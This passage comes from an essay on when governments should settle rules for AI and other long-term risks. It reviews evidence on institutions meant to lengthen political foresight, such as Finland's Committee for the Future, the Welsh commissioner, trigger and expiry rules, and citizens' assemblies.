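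Early rules can become entrenched too, as firms build their products and legal departments around them. Rinehart points out that large companies often want regulation because clear rules reduce their legal risk, so they may end up defending a bad law. A mistake could be especially hard to reverse in some of the areas where MacAskill and Moorhouse want to start designing institutions now. If a country gave legal rights to AI systems that turned out to have no experiences, it might have to take those rights away from millions of systems that people had grown attached to. Denying rights to systems that can suffer could be far worse. The question can still be studied now, but both dangers are reasons to put off a permanent answer.

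### Which decisions should come early?

Six questions help to separate decisions that governments should take early from those they can defer.

| Question | Decide early if | Defer if |
|---|---|---|
| Which will come first, the evidence or the damage? | The damage | The evidence |
| How quickly will correction become more expensive? | People and firms will soon depend on the technology | A later rule would cost about the same |
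| How long will the solution take to put in place? | Years | Weeks, using existing powers |
| Will the parties have more to lose from an agreement later? | Yes | No |
| How well do people understand the cause of the harm? | Well | Hardly at all |
| How hard would it be to undo the decision? | Easy | Hard |

A rule requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA is a good candidate for adoption before AI's effects are known. A toxin harms people in the same way whether or not AI helped design it, so lawmakers don't have to predict which program a criminal will use. They can also update the list of sequences to screen for as they learn more.

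Governments can mostly wait to decide on taxes to support people who lose their jobs to AI. Job losses should show up in employment figures while they are still limited, and governments already know how to change tax rates. But they should start collecting better employment figures now, because nobody can measure later what jobs were like before AI.

It is harder to say whether countries should agree on a treaty to limit the most dangerous AI systems before the effects of those systems are known. The systems could do damage before there is evidence that they are dangerous, countries may have more to lose by agreeing later, and inspections would take years to set up. But researchers disagree about which systems would be dangerous. AI also fits two of the descriptions of hard-to-regulate technologies in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, because its capabilities are broad and poorly defined,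 and much of the risk depends on how people respond to it.

In a case like this, governments could agree early on the parts that take longest, such as how to inspect a data centre, and leave the exact limits until they know more. They would also have to decide how long the treaty should last. An expiry date helps if a rule turns out to be wrong, but it can also let a useful rule lapse, as happened with the ban on bombing from balloons. A safer treaty would have regular reviews but keep the limit in force until the parties agree to change it.

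## What lengthens attention to the future or speeds up preparation?

Inspections and treaties take years to set up, so governments have to start before most voters can see the need. Researchers have tried to make people care more about the distant future, or to show them how many others already do. Governments have tried special committees, scientific advisers and rules that take effect automatically. Most of these measures are hard to evaluate because we rarely know what would have happened without them.

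### Experiments on concern for future generations

The best evidence comes from experiments on beliefs, because researchers can randomly assign people to groups. In 2024 American psychologists asked a representative sample of 1,000 adults about twenty measures to protect future generations, such as making Congress review the long-term effects of its laws. At least 69.9% supported each one. A second sample of 1,000 guessed how many Americans supported each measure, and their average guesses were too low by 28 to 46 percentage points. People made a much smaller error when they guessed how many generations others want to consider.

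The survey's design probably explains part of the gap. The psychologists chose the twenty most popular of fifty proposals and didn't mention what each would cost. The survey offered no neutral answer and counted "somewhat support" as support, while the people guessing may have had firmer support in mind.

The psychologists then tried to correct the error. They showed about half of another 796 people bar charts of the true support for ten of the measures. These people's estimates of public support rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, which mainly shows that they had read the charts. Their own support for the measures averaged 5.03 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 4.71 among people who saw no charts. The difference is 0.37 standard deviations, so a random person who saw the charts would be more supportive than a random person who didn't about 60% of the time. That is a fair-sized effect for a few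 bar charts, but people answered straight afterwards, so we don't know how long it lasted.

Other experiments try to make people care more about future people. In one exercise, adapted from a book by William MacAskill, participants imagine dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail and hearing a child who will soon walk there. They say whether they would pick up the pieces, then read that the harm would matter just as much if the child were cut in a century instead of next week. Finally, they write for two or three minutes about what they could do for future people.

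In their research on the seventh-generation principle, Law and colleagues gave this exercise to about half of 1,029 Americans. Those who did it felt some concern for more generations than those who didn't, by 0.37 standard deviations. The researchers also report that concern extended 1,000 years ahead instead of 250, but these distances seem to depend on where concern falls below a cut-off. If average concern falls by only 0.01 points per generation, raising it by 0.3 points for every generation moves that point by 30 generations, or 750 years. So a modest change in attitude can look enormous when expressed in years. Law and colleagues left the question of how long the effect lasts to later research.

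It is also unclear whether greater concern changes which policies people support. In an online test with 975 people, the same exercise raised support for measures for future generations by 0.21 standard deviations. In a representative sample of 1,004 people, it raised concern by 0.32 standard deviations but support by only 0.06, and the effect on support could easily be chance. Combining the two samples gives an effect on support of about 0.13. The comparison groups in these experiments read nothing, so some people who did the exercise may have just given the answers it encouraged.

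Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025), in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, also tested a role-play in which people led a committee to protect future generations. They ran three studies with 8,775 people, the last in five countries. Both the role-play and the bottle exercise increased concern for future people. But when participants had a fixed amount of concern to divide, they gave more to future generations and less to their own groups. Dividing a fixed amount is closer to the choice a government faces when it writes a budget.

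An experiment with real money was less encouraging. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the year 2050, in some cases in the voice of their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy, or on whether parents donated a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The letters also seemed to make a good outcome feel less likely.

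The result doesn't rule out a useful effect on donations. The donation rate was about three or four percentage points higher among parents who read a letter, but the true difference could be anything from a fall of two points to a rise of ten. The analysis also excluded parents who didn't read about both of the futures offered, which left 659 people in the report group and only 480 in the group with letters from their own child, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable.

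The amount of concern people express seems fairly easy to change for a few minutes. Correcting their beliefs about other people looks more promising for policy because it shifted support directly. But nobody has shown that it changes how people vote.

### Committees and commissioners for the future

Someone inside government could also have the job of looking ahead. In 1992 the Finnish MP Eero Paloheimo tabled a motion to require each government to report on long-term challenges. Of the 200 MPs, 167 signed it, even though senior officials thought existing committees could do the work. Finland was in a deep recession after the collapse of the Soviet Union, an important export market, which gave politicians a good reason to think about strategy. Parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000.

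The 17 MPs on the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future write parliament's reply to the government's report on the future and otherwise choose their own subjects. They don't examine bills. The Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future* page lists reports on genetic engineering and a 2014 report on a hundred opportunities from radical new technologies. According to *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, the committee's influence is mostly indirect, because members take what they learn to other committees and to their parties. A fair test of whether the committee speeds up preparation would be whether Finland passed laws on the technologies in the 2014 report sooner than its neighbours did.

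By 2023, ten national parliaments had a committee for the future or a similar body. *Proactive parliaments* (2025), a case study by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, describes their roles and effects as diverse. Some countries instead gave stronger powers to a single official, with mixed results.

| Institution | Powers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's committee (1993) | Replies to government reports and publishes its own | Permanent since 2000 |
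| Israel's commissioner (2001) | Could recommend laws and delay others | No successor after 2006, abolished in 2010 |
| Hungary's ombudsman (2008) | Could investigate and potentially delay policies | Merged into a more general office in 2012, with much weaker powers |
| Wales's commissioner (2016) | Can investigate public bodies, which must reply | Still operating |
| Argentina's Senate commission (2019) | Advised senators | Closed within months |

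*Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* argues that bodies with the power to obstruct laws make enemies who abolish them, while weak ones survive because they threaten nobody. Israel and Hungary fit this well, but Argentina's commission was weak and still didn't survive a change of government. With so few cases, we can't be confident that there is a trade-off between power and survival, but an institution that has lasted isn't necessarily effective.

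### What did the Welsh commissioner change?

Wales went further than Finland with its Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015, which requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. A commissioner advises these bodies and can review what they do. They must respond to the commissioner's recommendations but don't have to follow them.

The decision people most often connect with the commissioner is the rejection of a relief road for the M4, the main motorway into south Wales. The Welsh Government had planned to build the road around Newport for about £1.57 billion in 2019 prices, and a public inquiry's inspector found a compelling case for it. The First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the plan in June 2019. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019), written for the Welsh parliament, explains that he thought the road would cost too much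 and do too much damage to the wetlands it would cross. He said he would have rejected it even if the money had been available.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales (2019), then Sophie Howe, had objected to the road as a "short-term, 20th century solution" and welcomed the decision. Her objections may well have influenced it, but the government had just declared a climate emergency, and the reasons Drakeford gave could have led him to the same answer without her. Although Howe got the result she wanted, Clark (2019) reported in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act* that she then arranged a meeting with the government because they still disagreed about what the Act meant.

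Her successor, Derek Walker, failed to persuade the government to set aside funding for prevention that would grow over time. The Auditor General also suggested other ways to encourage such spending. The government rejected the Auditor General's recommendation in 2025, arguing that local bodies should control their own budgets. Its argument for local control was reasonable, but voters seldom reward spending on prevention.

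Wales has had a more modest success with its 13 public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards and other local bodies. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports that all 13 are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half before the commissioner's 2025 report. This is the commissioner's own account, and some boards might have started anyway. Still, a specific change soon after a specific recommendation is better evidence than general praise for the Act.

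The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) found that the Act had mixed results in its first ten years. Successive commissioners had used their strongest power, a formal review, only twice. Reviews are expensive, and an accounting change has stopped the commissioner from saving up for them. The office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. The committee wanted the next government to consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. But two academics had warned the committee about Israel, where a commissioner with considerable powers lasted only one term.

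In September 2024 the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, attached to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to consider future people when making decisions, but no court can enforce the promise. They also noted a proposal for a special envoy and scheduled a high-level review for the General Assembly session that begins in September 2028. As of late 2026, there is no good evidence that the declaration has changed any country's decisions.

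### Technical advice for legislators

A legislature can care about the future and still not understand a new technology. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that its members would have their own experts and wouldn't have to rely on the executive branch's. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office's work. Its staff consulted outside specialists and set out the choices for Congress, usually without recommending one.

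In 1984, for example, the office published a paper on President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The paper concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Defense Department wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office stood by it after outside reviewers had examined it. Congress had wanted this kind of independent advice, but the dispute also shows how an office that gives it makes enemies.

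A new Republican majority stopped funding the office in 1995, to save money and because some members considered it politically biased. It had cost about $20 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so a later majority could bring it back by funding it.

Part of the work moved to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which began trial technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team has since published several reports on AI. France set up a parliamentary office for technology assessment in 1983, and Britain and Germany followed by 1990. These European offices have outlasted the American office that inspired them, perhaps partly because they are smaller.

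A good assessment gives legislators earlier warning, but it may still arrive too late. The Office of Technology Assessment often took more than a year over a major study. AI models change so quickly that a study that takes that long could describe systems nobody uses any more. Short updates would help, as long as the staff already know the subject when a legislator asks.

The office's influence is hard to measure. The number of studies it produced shows that it was active, and its supporters credit it with saving far more money than it cost. But we can't know what would have happened in the 1980s without it, and a member of Congress who cites a study may have already decided how to vote.

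### Rules with triggers

Even well-informed legislators may take years to agree. They can save time by deciding in advance what should happen if a measurement crosses a threshold, so that nobody has to win a vote during a crisis.

Since 1970, American states have had to offer extra weeks of unemployment benefit when unemployment among insured workers reaches a set level. Under the basic rule, the rate must be at least 5% and at least 120% of the average for the same period in the previous two years.

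The second condition caused trouble after the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 3% to 6% and stays there. The state pays the extra benefit in the first year at 6%, when the rate is 200% of the average for the previous two years, and in the second year, when it is 133%. In the third year it is 100%, so the benefit stops, even though just as many people are out of work. Congress therefore let states compare with the previous three years instead.

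This is how triggers typically fail. People choose a number that fits the problem they have in mind, and the problem then takes a different form. The EU's threshold for the computing power used to train AI models could fail in the same way. A trigger based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely but be harder to measure.

AI companies have tried such triggers themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic treated doubt as a reason for caution, at least in that decision, whereas leaded petrol stayed on sale because nobody had proved harm. But a company that sets its own threshold can change it when a competitor gets ahead, so an outside body would need to control both the test and the threshold.

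### Rules with expiry dates

An expiry date makes it easier to pass a rule early because legislators know they will get a chance to reconsider it. It also requires whoever wants to keep the rule to make the case for it. Whether this leads to a real review depends on what legislators know when the date arrives.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act with expiry dates on some of its surveillance powers. One of these, section 215, let the government demand business records. From 2006 the government used it to secretly collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress renewed section 215 several times while the public and many members of Congress didn't know about the collection.

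In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme. When section 215 came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. Section 215 had always had an expiry date, but this led to a serious review only once people knew what they were voting on.

An AI law with an expiry date would therefore also need to require publication of the evidence well before the renewal vote. Otherwise legislators are likely to renew the law out of habit, or let it lapse because they are busy with something else.

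### Citizens' assemblies

Unlike elected politicians, members of a citizens' assembly don't have to worry about the next election. They are chosen by lottery to resemble the population, and they hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends and make recommendations.

Ireland used a citizens' assembly to consider abortion, which politicians had avoided for years. In April 2017, 64% of the assembly's voting members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, though many of them wanted a time limit. A year later, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The assembly's vote came close to predicting the public's decision, and the assembly gave politicians a safe way to take up the issue. But opinion was already changing, so Ireland might have reached the same result more slowly without it.

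France's climate convention was less successful. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", and its 150 citizens produced 149 in about nine months. The government then dropped or weakened many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Even good recommendations from an assembly can achieve little if nobody has to act on them.

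Assemblies are also slow and small. AI could help with both by letting many groups talk at once and summarising what they think. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a test of an AI system called the Habermas Machine. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the best one, and the AI revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together.

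That result is useful because mediators are scarce and the AI can work with hundreds of groups at once. But the system didn't check facts, so a group that agreed on a mistaken belief about vaccines could have received a well-written summary of it. The experiment also couldn't show whether the discussions would lead to better laws.

Taiwan has used a similar approach for a real decision. In March 2024, about 450 citizens met online in small groups to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used fake videos of celebrities. Software helped moderate and summarise the discussions. In July, the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. Four months is quick, but few people defend fraud, and the government already wanted to act. Moving that fast would be harder on a question that divides people, such as whether to halt the training of more powerful AI.

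### The 10,000-year clock

The Long Now Foundation wrote in its founding text that it hoped its clock would appeal to people's imagination and change how they think about time, as photographs of Earth from space had changed how they think about the environment. Builders have since been working on the full-size clock inside a mountain in west Texas, with money from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

There is no evidence that the clock has made anyone look further ahead or changed any decision. People who know about it are probably more interested in the distant future than most, but that may be why they heard of it. Researchers could learn more if they offered visits by lottery and questioned the winners and losers a year later.

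Even the comparison with photographs of Earth is uncertain. The *Earthrise* picture dates from December 1968, sixteen months before the first Earth Day. But Rachel Carson had published *Silent Spring*, her book on pesticides, in 1962, and a large oil spill fouled the California coast in January 1969. The photographs may have served the environmental movement more as a symbol than as a way to attract members.

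The foundation also proposed a library beside the clock. The library might keep a "Responsibility Record" of policy decisions with long-term consequences. It is easier to see how this record could help than how the clock could. If Congress had been required to reread the experts' 1926 warning about leaded petrol every five years, somebody might have asked much sooner for the independent research the experts wanted.
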